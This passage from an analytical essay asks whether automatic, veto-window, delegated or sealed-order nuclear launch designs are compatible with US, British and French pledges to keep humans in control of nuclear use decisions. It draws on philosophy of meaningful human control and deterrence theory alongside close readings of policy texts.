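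The third answer is that control depends on whether the outcome responds to the facts and to people's reasons as they stand at the time. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known version. Diplomats and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the kind of authority people should keep over weapons, but its meaning is contested. The 2023 American bill has its own definition. Russia objects to using the phrase in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it.

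Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a very similar dispute about autonomous weapons. Roorda had argued that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when planning an attack and choosing the weapon, even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. Others, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insisted that a human operator make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time, but they did not accept that following the current procedures would be enough. They proposed two conditions, both of which a system has to meet.

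They call the first condition *tracking*, after an idea in the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They illustrate it with a television viewer who believes Roger Federer is about to win Wimbledon, unaware that rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. If Federer does win, the belief is true only by luck, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to both the relevant facts and the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that its behavior would change if either did.

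For an automatic launch system, this gives three tests:

- If the country had been attacked, the system would have launched.
- If the country had not been attacked, the system would not have launched.
- If the president had come to have good reason not to launch, the system would not have launched.

A system that relies on silence alone fails the second test, like the television viewer. Even if it launches after a real attack, it would also have launched after a cut cable. An independent sensor for nuclear explosions would help, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept imperfect reliability as long as somebody sets a reasonable threshold for it. But no sensor could have detected the president's change of mind at hour 5, so better equipment would not solve the problem with the third test.

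A defender could ask whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave this open, and the answer may be designers or lawmakers rather than the operator. They also say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control, because it does what the commander wants. A president might likewise want a system that nobody can cancel, for example so that an enemy isn't tempted to capture the president and force a cancellation. This is a reasonable defense of a system with no cancel function, but the system in the example was designed to let the president cancel, and the cancel function worked until the link failed.

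*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who distinguish narrow reasons close in time to an action, such as an intention to brake now, from more distant and general ones. A system can follow the narrow reasons perfectly and still fail the general ones. In the case of the cut cable, the system follows a narrow instruction exactly and starts the war that the president armed it to prevent. The paper also reports a stricter view, on which a system has to respond to the reasons people *ought* to act on, not just the ones they do act on. That view would count against the president who really did want a launch after any silence, whatever the cause.

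The second condition is *tracing*, which requires that a system's behavior trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for what it does. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of responsible choices at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. The president at hour 0 seems to meet this condition, which is why the advance-decision argument is so appealing.

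Even tracing could fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for using it. Similarly, an engineer may know how often the communication links break down but not expect to be held responsible for a nuclear war, while a president who does expect to be held responsible may have had only a ten-minute briefing on the links.

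Adding a duty officer does not by itself solve these problems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person in the loop lacks control if their task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. Podvig made much the same point about the officer in the Russian bunker. The officer improves tracking only if they have information the equipment lacks, such as from a working line to another command post, and permission to act on it.

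### When silence counts as consent

In a veto window, the system launches unless a human cancels. A defender might say that a president who does not cancel has agreed, but the old legal maxim that those who keep silent seem to consent applies, in its fuller form, only to people who could and should have spoken.

*A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* recounts the philosopher's example of a company chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. Members who say nothing have consented only if they know that the chairman is asking for their consent and have a definite and reasonable period in which to object. Edward notes in *Unintentional Consent* that Simmons's list also requires the means of objecting to be reasonably easy.

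A president who is awake and fully informed, has an open line and deliberately lets the countdown run out meets these conditions, except perhaps the one about reasonable time, since the countdown may last only minutes. According to the entry on consent in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, an omission can express consent if it amounts to a morally significant choice, as this one would. But the system also launches when the president is asleep or cut off and makes no such choice, so it does not depend on consent, even if silence sometimes expresses it.

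Automatic launch raises a different problem, because its designers treat silence as evidence that an attack has destroyed the leadership, not as consent. People can agree in advance to let their later silence count as consent, but only if they will be able to break that silence. A customer who tells a bank to pay the rent every month, for example, can cancel the payments at any time. Even if the president made such an agreement at hour 0, they would be silent once the link had failed whether or not they wanted the launch, so their silence could not count as consent.

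### Threatening to retaliate and retaliating

Under Premise 2, arming the system and launching the missiles are one decision. Philosophers writing about nuclear deterrence argued for a long time about whether that is true, as they tried to work out how a leader could be right to threaten a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably see through a bluff. The intention is very likely to deter the enemy, but if it fails, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation knows it would then have conclusive moral reasons to hold back. Kavka concluded that the nation would be right to form the intention even though acting on it would be wrong. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead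 to, but a deterrent intention affects the enemy directly, and if it succeeds the act never takes place. A leader can therefore want to have the intention while strongly wanting never to carry it out.

A rational and good leader who knows that retaliation would be wrong cannot simply decide to intend it. The leader could instead delegate retaliation to someone or something else. Kavka mentions people known to want revenge, machines programmed to retaliate, and the leader's own future self, deliberately corrupted until it is willing to retaliate.

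A dead-man system is one of Kavka's machines, and his account of why a leader might want one poses a problem for premise 2. The machine is useful because the leader might refuse to launch when the time came. At hour 0 the president chooses to deter an attack and accepts some risk of a launch in doing so. That makes the president responsible for the launch, as the drunk driver is for the crash, but the purpose of the system was that nobody would have to decide later whether to launch.

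The best support for premise 2 comes from the philosopher David Gauthier's early work. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs his argument: intending to retaliate is rational because it deters, and nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliating must be rational too, as long as nothing has changed except that the threat has failed. On this view, the later act is rational because the earlier intention was, so a leader who has decided in advance has no separate question to answer after the attack.

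Several philosophers rejected this. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. MacIntosh reports an objection from Mark Vorobej that the best policy before an attack is to be ready to retaliate, but the best policy afterwards is not to retaliate, because there is nothing left to deter. Someone who always chooses the best policy would therefore drop the first one as soon as it failed.

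In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier eventually changed his mind and accepted that when a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it was a mistake. He still thought it could be rational to carry out some failed threats. A firm might lose money by punishing a competitor for cutting prices, but gain overall from being the kind of firm that does so. By contrast, carrying out an "apocalyptic threat" would bring utter disaster on the person who made it, and no benefits from a policy of carrying out threats could make up for that. He concluded that a rational person cannot knowingly and sincerely make such a threat.

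Even Gauthier's earlier theory let people abandon a plan if circumstances were quite different from what they had expected, as they would be if the cable were cut. In the 1994 paper he added that people may reasonably change their minds when their values and priorities change, which may be what happened to the president at hour 5. Once the link is lost, an armed automatic system cannot be stopped for either reason. MacIntosh compares a disposition that nobody can revoke to a dead-man switch. Installing one might be rational, but it then produces behavior regardless of what the person prefers.

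Kavka's critics include philosophers, such as Anthony Kenny, who hold that it is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do, and that nuclear deterrence is therefore immoral even if it works. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, calls this the most familiar moral objection to deterrence and rejects it, although he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against the policy. Lewis agreed with Kavka's reasoning but thought it was irrelevant to actual American policy. The paradox arises only if nothing except a sincere intention to retaliate will deter, and Kavka himself expected few real cases of this. Lewis listed other ways to deter, including bluffing, leaving the enemy uncertain and "making retaliation automatic". He thus treated automatic retaliation as a way to deter *without* intending to retaliate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that arming the system is itself the decision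 to launch.

None of this proves that a dead-man launch breaks a pledge. These philosophers were asking whether retaliation would be rational or right, and the pledges guarantee neither, since a human can keep full control and still decide badly. But their distinction between arming and launching still applies, because the two are separate acts, done for different reasons and with different facts available. Premise 2 is true in a limited sense, because the president did decide that a launch should follow. Whether that is the decision a government promised to leave to humans depends on how one reads the pledge.

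### A lenient and a strict reading

On the **lenient reading**, a launch is consistent with the pledge if someone with the authority to order it decided beforehand that it should happen under stated conditions, and those conditions then occurred. On the **strict reading**, a human must act after the triggering event to bring about the launch.

Under the strict reading, the triggering event has to be the last condition that the design requires. Otherwise, a government with a system like Perimeter could satisfy that reading by calling the warning of attack the trigger and counting the preliminary command as the human act that followed. In automatic mode, though, nobody would have to do anything after the explosions and the loss of contact, so the system does not satisfy the strict reading.

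| Design | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Veto window | Allowed | Ruled out, even if the president chooses not to cancel |
| Delegation on silence | Allowed | Allowed, because the people who receive the authority must give the order |
| Sealed orders, such as the British letters of last resort | Allowed | Allowed, because the commander must open the orders and carry them out |

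Under the lenient reading, a launch triggered by accidental silence complies with the pledge if the leader's stated condition was silence, but violates it if the condition was an attack. This is awkward because the equipment and the destruction are identical in both cases. The lenient reading also allows the launch at hour 6, against the wishes of the only person who decided on it.

The strict reading avoids both results and better fits the ordinary meaning of "control". It is still fairly undemanding because it requires an act but not a judgment, so an officer who turns a key whenever a light comes on would satisfy it. Its main weakness is that the lenient reading is hard to rule out if a government has promised only that a human will make the decision, without saying when.

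## "A human in the loop": the American posture review of 2022

The American promise of October 2022 also covers what happens after the decision, which leaves less room for the lenient reading. The Biden administration made it in a Nuclear Posture Review, a document in which each new administration from Bill Clinton's to Biden's outlined its nuclear policy. Payne (2023) writes in *Expert Commentary on the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* that Congress received a classified version in March 2022. The public version came out on 27 October. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon published it in the same document as its National Defense Strategy.

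An administration uses a posture review to explain its policy to the public, allies and enemies, not to give orders to the forces. Commanders draw up war plans from separate employment guidance, which the president approves and which is mostly secret. The administration said in the 2022 review that it would update that guidance afterwards. Outsiders can therefore check what it promised in public, but not whether it instructed Strategic Command to keep the promise.

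The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review makes this promise in a single sentence on page 13. It commits the United States "in all cases" to "maintain" a human "in the loop". The commitment covers "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start ("initiate") or stop ("terminate") the use of nuclear weapons.

### A sentence about accidents, written with AI in mind

The "human in the loop" sentence ends a paragraph about unintended escalation, meaning accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. Earlier in the paragraph, the administration denied that American land-based missiles are on "hair trigger" alert and described safeguards against a "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized launch". It also said that the United States can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces can survive a first strike. The paragraph does not mention artificial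 intelligence.

The promise therefore covers any kind of automation, which makes it broader than a pledge that only restricts AI.

Its history, however, concerns AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended that the United States publicly affirm its existing policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The commission also wanted similar commitments from Russia and China. The U.S. Congress' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a bill, quotes both the recommendation and the review's sentence in its findings.

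In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, two former officials describe how the sentence got into the review. Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, was at the White House in mid-2021 and suggested a statement that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decisions. He remembers Pentagon officials finding the idea weird and asking why anyone would do that. He says the sentence got in almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". Pranay Vaddi, who later ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, remembers more enthusiasm, and says the drafters and the leaders who approved the review wanted something in it about AI. Both men say the sentence was meant to address AI, although it doesn't mention AI.

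The promise is worded generally, and the paragraph is about accidents, which a faulty relay can cause as easily as a faulty AI model. An official who wanted a simple automatic launch system could cite this history to argue that the promise was only about AI, but the argument would be weak. Vaddi himself remarked that the United States could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago, without any AI.

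### Clause by clause

The phrase "in all cases" leaves no exception for a crisis, a surprise attack or a war that has already gone nuclear. But it applies only to the commitment that follows it, which is about presidential decisions.

The administration put "in the loop" in quotation marks but did not define it. The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorize specific targets. That definition suits a drone better than a nuclear missile, whose targets are chosen by planners long before any crisis, not by the launch crew. The ordinary meaning fits better: a step waits for a person to act. This excludes a system with a human only *on* the loop. The sentence does not specify the person's rank or require that they be free to refuse.

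The "informing" stage includes many steps. Elsewhere in the review, the administration listed five functions of nuclear command and control: detecting and assessing an attack, planning, holding the conference at which the president decides, receiving and carrying out the president's orders, and directing the forces. The first three inform the decision. If every step in them were "critical", the United States would have been breaking its promise the day it was published, because nobody approves each satellite reading. The administration didn't list the critical steps, but the word must mean something narrower. A sensible guess is that it covers the judgments officers make about the data, such as how confident they are that an attack is under way.

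The same review calls for "advanced decision support technology" in the command network, so the administration cannot have meant to keep machines out of the informing stage. McGuire objects that people often misstate the policy as a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command and control, which he calls "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be hugely useful for early warning. The promise seems to require that a person stand between the machine's output and the president. An officer with one minute to pass on an assessment and no means of checking it would still meet that requirement.

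The sentence commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop before and after the decision. The drafters did not explicitly promise that a human would make the decision itself, but assumed that the president would.

A president can "terminate" a nuclear war only after it has begun, so the promise must still apply after the first explosion. McGuire describes the policy more narrowly. He insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but says that once they are flying "all bets are off". He is sure that commanders would then be making delegated decisions, and thinks AI might be making some too, possibly including decisions to use more nuclear weapons. He may be right about what would happen, but that would be hard to reconcile with "in all cases" or "terminate". Since he proposed the original statement, his view suggests that officials might quickly set the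 promise aside in a war.

Vaddi raises a related case in which a president approves "option 1A", a strike on an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and destroy the targets without further human approval. The United States has no such nuclear weapons, and Vaddi was looking about 30 years ahead. He leaves open whether each weapon would need separate human approval. The 2022 sentence suggests that it would, since finding the target and releasing the weapon are surely critical to executing the president's decision. McGuire said he would probably favor a clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, which suggests he doesn't think the 2022 sentence already provides one.

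### The four designs

In the earlier example, a president arms a system to launch after an hour's silence. On the lenient reading, the president decided when arming the system, so a government that had promised only a human *decision* would have kept its promise. The American promise also requires a human for the actions that carry out the decision. Those actions currently include sending the order, comparing the codes and turning the keys, and an automatic system would perform all of them with nobody involved.

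The administration promised to "maintain" a human in the loop, and in the arrangement it was maintaining, people act after the president's order has gone out. A system that replaced those people would abolish that arrangement. The word "maintain" therefore counts against any argument that arming the system was the last critical action and that everything afterwards is merely mechanical, like a missile's flight.

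| Design | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Words that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch | Ruled out | Allowed only if arming the system was the last critical action | "executing" |
| Veto window | Ruled out | The same | "in the loop", since the human is only on it |
| Delegation on silence | Allowed | Allowed | "decisions by the President", since an officer makes this one |
| Sealed orders | Allowed | Allowed | "executing", since a commander carries out the orders |

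The veto window also raises a problem at the informing stage, because its countdown begins when the warning system reports an attack. If no officer has to confirm the report first, a machine performs one of the most critical informing actions on its own.

Sealed orders and delegation are both consistent with the promise, but for different reasons. A commander who opens a letter from the president is carrying out a presidential decision, so the promise applies and the commander fulfills it. An officer who receives launch authority after contact with the leaders is lost makes a new decision that is not the president's, so the promise does not apply.

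### When no president can decide

If an attack kills the president but a successor survives, the promise still applies, because the successor holds the president's powers. Vaddi speaks of "the president or his successor" making the original decision. The promise is harder to apply if nobody in the line of succession is alive and reachable.

Read literally, the sentence then doesn't apply, because there is no presidential decision to inform or execute. A machine could arguably launch in these circumstances without breaking the promise. The drafters probably assumed that there can be no launch without a presidential decision, since only the president has the authority to order one. But that holds only if no president has delegated this authority in advance. Eisenhower delegated it to his commanders, and his next two successors kept the arrangement.

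A better reply starts from who would have to approve an American dead-man system. It is hard to imagine the military installing one without the president's consent, and a defender of the system has to say what that consent was:

- If it was a decision to launch under stated conditions, it was a decision "by the President", so a human must be in the loop when it is executed. An automatic launch breaks the promise.
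- If it was only permission for the machine to decide later, the sentence does not apply. But then no human decided to launch, and the defender can no longer say that the president did.

The sentence does not rule out the second option, though other rules would stand in the way, including sole authority and the policy that the commission described as already in force. Anyone who used this gap would have to admit to having let a machine decide on nuclear war, which the policy's supporters meant to prevent.

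The sentence covers only the president's decisions, so it does not require a human to inform or execute a decision by a general who has inherited the authority through delegation. The general could leave the whole execution to a machine and still comply with the letter of the promise. The commission's formula requires that humans authorize nuclear use and does not mention the president, so it would apply to the general's decision, but not to the steps that follow.

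The review also states that the command system must work "at all times and under all circumstances", including after a nuclear attack. This could conflict with the first commitment. If everyone entitled to give the order were dead or cut off, the United States could not both respond and keep a human in the loop. The administration did not say which commitment it would abandon. It sought to make this situation less likely by better protecting command posts and communication links. If the forces can survive a first strike, as it claimed, there should be some time to find a surviving leader.

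McGuire said the United States has planned extensively for decapitation and built in redundancy, so removing humans would add a lot of risk for little benefit. In his view, Russia has an automated system because it doesn't trust its people to carry out an order, whereas American officers train to do so. This is a good explanation of why an American government would not want a dead hand, but it leaves open whether the 2022 promise would forbid one.

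Curtis McGiffin, co-author of the 2019 proposal for an American dead hand, wrote a hostile commentary on the review for Payne's collection. He listed four main faults, including the cancellation of weapons programs and too much faith in arms control. The promise to keep a human in the loop was not among them, even though he cited his dead-hand article. This omission proves little, since he may have overlooked the sentence, but a promise that plainly ruled out his proposal would have been an obvious target.

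### A directive and a framework

People often cite two later American documents alongside the review. The first is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its general policy on autonomy in weapons, which took effect on 25 January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, describes it as the first major update since 2012. The directive's stated purpose is to set policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions and to make failures less likely and less harmful. Its central standard is that people must be able to exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force, which is looser than requiring a human in the loop.

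The directive would be a poor safeguard against a dead-man launch. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. A switch that fires an existing war plan does not select targets, because planners chose them years before. It could therefore fall outside the definition and still launch hundreds of missiles without any human action.

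Pentagon officials use "in the loop" loosely when they discuss this directive. In a June 2026 statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department described the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. Yet the directive sets rules for weapons that can attack without further human input. If the phrase can cover someone who only switched the weapon on, the same usage would again allow the lenient reading of the nuclear promise.

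The second document was a framework for governing AI in national security, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024 with a presidential memorandum known as NSM-25. It barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human from the steps that inform and execute a president's nuclear decisions. The framework turned the review's promise into an internal prohibition, but a narrower one, because it governed only AI and would not have barred an automatic launch system built from timers and relays.

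President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as outdated and burdensome, and says the new memorandum rescinds it. The framework depended on NSM-25, so it presumably lapsed at the same time. The fact sheet promises AI systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and a clear chain of command, but does not mention nuclear weapons.

The new memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a yearly review of the directive, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to warn against a hasty rewrite. He treated the 2023 directive as the policy then in force and asked how the Pentagon would protect commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, as the Washington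 Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted that week. The 2023 text remains the policy until the Pentagon issues a replacement.

### Where the promise stands in late 2026

The best evidence that the Biden-era promise survives is the Trump administration's national report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration promised in that report, published in May 2026, to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use.

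The wording is slightly weaker, though. The 2022 promise put a human in the loop for "all actions critical" to informing and executing, and the 2026 version omits that phrase. Officials could not use a person at one critical step to justify automating another under the 2022 text, but a single officer somewhere in each stage might now be enough. The administration may have wanted a shorter sentence, and nothing public suggests that it meant to loosen the policy. An automatic launch would still fail on the strict reading, because nobody would be in the loop for execution.

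A Pentagon spokesperson also addressed the question during the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. According to Vaddi, the spokesperson said the department still insisted on a human in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and was not considering handing that decision to AI. The statement is reassuring about AI, but it covers only the decision itself, while the review also covers the steps before and after.

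No newer posture review has replaced the 2022 one. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate on 3 March 2026 that the administration would not conduct a formal review. He called the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good". That policy dates from 2018, and American posture reviews did not include the human in the loop until 2022, so his praise does not cover that promise. In their statement to the treaty conference, American diplomats named the 2026 National Defense Strategy and National Security Strategy as the government's most recent published policies. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* describes the National Defense Strategy as relatively light on nuclear detail.

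The Pentagon has been conducting a review of strategy instead of a posture review, and *Trump's Nuclear Review* (Edelman, Creedon and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "close hold mini review". Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed it in Omaha in August. They want more limited nuclear options for the president, and they said that declaratory policy had not changed, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Declaratory policy usually means what a state says about when it would use nuclear weapons. The 2022 review covers it in a separate passage, four pages before the commitment to keep a human in the loop, so their assurance does not clearly cover that commitment.

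More limited options would make the unsettled parts of the promise matter more. A war fought with a few small weapons at a time would involve many decisions after the first, when McGuire expects delegation and perhaps AI to take over. The review is also looking at the secret employment guidance. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Colby said that work was more about the responsibilities of the head of Strategic Command and the authorities of the defense secretary. Such guidance would be a natural place to settle who may act when no president can, but neither Colby nor Correll has said publicly whether it will.

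## "Human control and involvement": the statements of the United States, Britain and France

The United States made a similar promise with Britain and France three months before the Biden administration published its posture review. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) contains the promise. It is a three-page working paper that the three governments submitted on 29 July 2022 to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, most of the world's countries have renounced nuclear weapons, and the five it recognizes as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have undertaken to negotiate towards disarmament. Members meet every few years to review how well they are all keeping these commitments.

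Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and the three states wrote the paper partly to show that they were handling their nuclear weapons better than Russia was. They called themselves "responsible custodians" and told Russia to stop its nuclear threats. When the conference opened, their ministers referred to the paper in the UK government's *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022) but did not repeat the promise about human control. The promise is one of nine items in a list, and the paper was not formally edited, so lawyers may not have checked every word.

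### Three items in one list

The list is in paragraph 5 and concerns ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Three items bear on dead-man designs:

- **Item (v), time:** the governments have procedures for "a deliberate process" that gives leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis.
- **Item (vi), positive control:** they keep their weapons "safe, secure and under persistent positive control", in order to prevent "accidents, incidents and unauthorized detonations".
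- **Item (vii), human control:** in line with "long-standing policy", they will maintain "human control and involvement" in every step that is "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

Items (v) and (vi) describe what the governments say they already do, while item (vii) is a promise about the future. A government would break that promise if it took humans out of the launch process, whereas giving its leaders less time to decide would make its description false. The three governments also offered the list as a source of measures that the whole conference could endorse, so they were proposing a standard for other nuclear powers as well as describing their own policies.

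"Sufficient time" covers very different situations. An American president who wants to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed may have less than ten minutes to decide. British submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire, according to the United Kingdom's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), which presents this as a way to allow more time for a decision. France has dismantled all its land-based missiles, as its foreign minister told the next review conference in the *Statement by the Minister* (2026). Neither Britain nor France has silo missiles that an attacker could destroy in the first half hour, so neither shares the main American reason for launching on warning.

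### Compared with the American sentence

The joint commitment and the American one both use the phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing", which covers the steps before and after the decision. Neither explicitly requires a human to make the decision itself. The classified American review predates the joint paper, so American officials may well have settled their wording first, but nothing public shows which sentence was based on the other.

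The American promise is to keep a human "in the loop", while the joint one is to maintain human "control and involvement". The American phrase is more exact because it has a fairly settled meaning. The joint phrase does not, but promising both control and involvement requires more of a government than promising either alone. An officer who turns a key whenever a light comes on is involved in the launch but has little control over it. A president who armed an automatic system and then lost the link to it could be said to control the launch, if control belongs to whoever wrote the rule, but is not involved when it happens.

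The three governments' joint paper names no decision-maker. The American sentence refers to decisions "by the President", while the joint text refers to "sovereign" ones, probably in part because three countries with different constitutions had to sign it. Allies have also used the word to mark a decision as belonging to one state and not to the alliance. For example, when France defended a new plan for closer nuclear cooperation with European partners at the 2026 review conference, it said it would share neither the ultimate decision nor its planning or execution. That keeps allies out of all three stages but leaves open how far France might automate them.

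The joint promise does not name a decision-maker, so it applies to any sovereign decision, including one by a general who has inherited launch authority. The American promise does not cover that general's decision. The joint text also covers decisions "concerning" nuclear use, a broader category than decisions to start or stop it, which would presumably include arming a dead-man system.

The texts differ less than they seem to in two other respects. The joint promise lacks the American words "in all cases", but it covers "all" critical actions. Turning the keys is just as critical during a nuclear war, which would weaken any government's argument that the promise applies only in normal conditions. Neither the joint paper nor the American sentence mentions artificial intelligence, and both promises apply to a timer and a relay as much as to a trained model.

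The governments claim to be following "long-standing policy" only in the joint paper. This means they did not think they were changing anything. They presumably regarded their practice in July 2022 as consistent with their promise, so that practice is useful evidence of what they meant.

### The four designs under all three items

| Design | (v) Time for leaders | (vi) Positive control | (vii) Human control and involvement |
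|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch | Consistent, and might even help | Ruled out, unless an order given in advance counts | Ruled out on the strict reading, since nobody is involved in carrying out the launch |
| Veto window | Ruled out in practice | The same | Ruled out, though a defender could say that the power to cancel is a form of control |
| Delegation on silence | Consistent | Consistent, since the forces still wait for an order | Consistent |
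| Sealed orders | Doubtful, since the leader decides before the crisis | Doubtful, since silence leads to the opening of the orders | Consistent |

People who want a dead-man system could find some support in item (v). According to Podvig, the Soviet arrangement let leaders wait because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. An official today could argue that an automatic launch system would likewise give the president more time to gather information, which the three governments say they want.

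Item (vii) is also the best argument against a veto window. At present, an American president who needs longer than ten minutes can take it, at the risk of losing the silo missiles. Under a veto window, the missiles would launch at the end of a countdown unless the president cancelled, so taking longer would itself cause the launch. The wording of item (vii) rules this out less clearly than the American phrase "in the loop", because a president who can cancel has some control, and one who watches the clock is in a sense involved. But the governments promised to *maintain* control and involvement, and under a veto window the missiles would launch even if the president were asleep.

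Positive control seems to be the clearest obstacle to automatic launch, because forces under it do not launch when they receive no orders. However, the three governments did not define the term, and they said its purpose was to prevent accidents and unauthorized detonations. A defender of automatic launch could argue that a launch the president authorized in advance is neither. That might be true after a real attack, but a launch triggered because someone cut a cable by mistake is an accident by any ordinary standard. A system that launches when communications are lost cannot distinguish the two cases.

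The argument about the remaining item, (vii), is much the same as for the American sentence. A defender who relies on the lenient reading has to argue that arming the system was the last critical action, and the word "involvement" makes that harder.

### What British practice implies

Britain signed the joint paper while keeping its letters of last resort, the sealed orders that a submarine commander opens if the government appears to have been destroyed. The letters are Britain's best-known nuclear custom, so British officials almost certainly had them in mind when they signed. Either the paper allows authority to pass to a person when the government stops communicating, or British practice is in tension with it.

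The case for the first view rests mainly on the phrase "long-standing policy". The letters are decades older than the paper, and a government that promises to maintain its policy does not normally mean to abandon part of it. People also carry out every step of the British procedure, which is all that item (vii) requires. They write the letter, judge what the silence means, open the safe, and fire the missiles or hold back.

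The case for the second view starts with the other two items. A new prime minister writes the letter when there is no crisis to gather information about, so the "deliberate process" of item (v) takes place before there is anything to deliberate on. Strict positive control is also hard to reconcile with a commander who hears nothing for long enough and then opens a letter that may be an order to fire. If the letter leaves the decision to the commander, no one who counts as a leader under item (v) makes it. On this view, the signature is weak evidence, because governments sign broad statements of principle without checking every practice against them, and the drafters may never have discussed the letters.

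The first view seems right about item (vii), and the second has a point about item (vi). Britain's best answer on item (vi) is the stated purpose of positive control, since a launch on the prime minister's written instructions is not unauthorized. Such a launch could still be a mistake if the commander has misjudged why messages stopped. Several days' notice to fire makes this less likely, because a submarine hidden at sea can keep listening without losing its missiles.

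If the first view is correct, the three governments do not object to silence as such, provided a person acts afterwards. But the British example also gives defenders of automatic launch an argument. A commander who follows an order to retaliate is carrying out a decision that a prime minister, who may now be dead, made months or years before. If that counts as a "sovereign decision", then so does a president's decision to arm a system. The example does not support automating the execution, which in Britain depends on the commander and crew.

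### Britain and France on their own

In June 2022, a month before the joint paper, the British government published its own pledge in its defense AI strategy. According to the Arms Control Association, it promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however Britain uses AI in its strategic systems, and urged other nuclear powers to promise the same. Unlike the joint paper, the pledge mentions AI, and it clearly allows for AI somewhere in the system. It applies to control of the weapons, not just to the steps around a decision.

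The British pledge requires political control "at all times." In the example of the president who arms a system and loses the link five hours later, nobody has that control during the last hour, so an automatic launch would break the British pledge more clearly than the joint one. A veto window that ran out while the prime minister was unreachable would also break the British pledge.

The letters of last resort might also break Britain's pledge. The commander is a naval officer, not a politician, and opens the letter only when the political leadership seems to be gone. In its 2025 draft report, the British government explained political control by saying that "only the Prime Minister can authorize their use". A letter ordering retaliation fits that explanation if an authorization can outlive the person who gave it, but a letter telling the commander to decide fits it badly. To reconcile its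 pledge with its practice, Britain therefore has to accept something close to the lenient reading, on which a leader's control continues through instructions written in advance. No other government discussed so far depends on that reading for an arrangement it openly keeps.

French statements add less. The Arms Control Association lists no separate French formula on AI and nuclear weapons, only texts that France agreed with others and its national report for the 2026 review conference. The report repeats the 2022 joint commitment under a heading about control over the weapons and the decision to use them, whereas the commitment itself refers to informing and executing decisions. Because France repeated the commitment unchanged, the heading probably reflects how the report is organized rather than a difference in policy.

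### The clause in other documents

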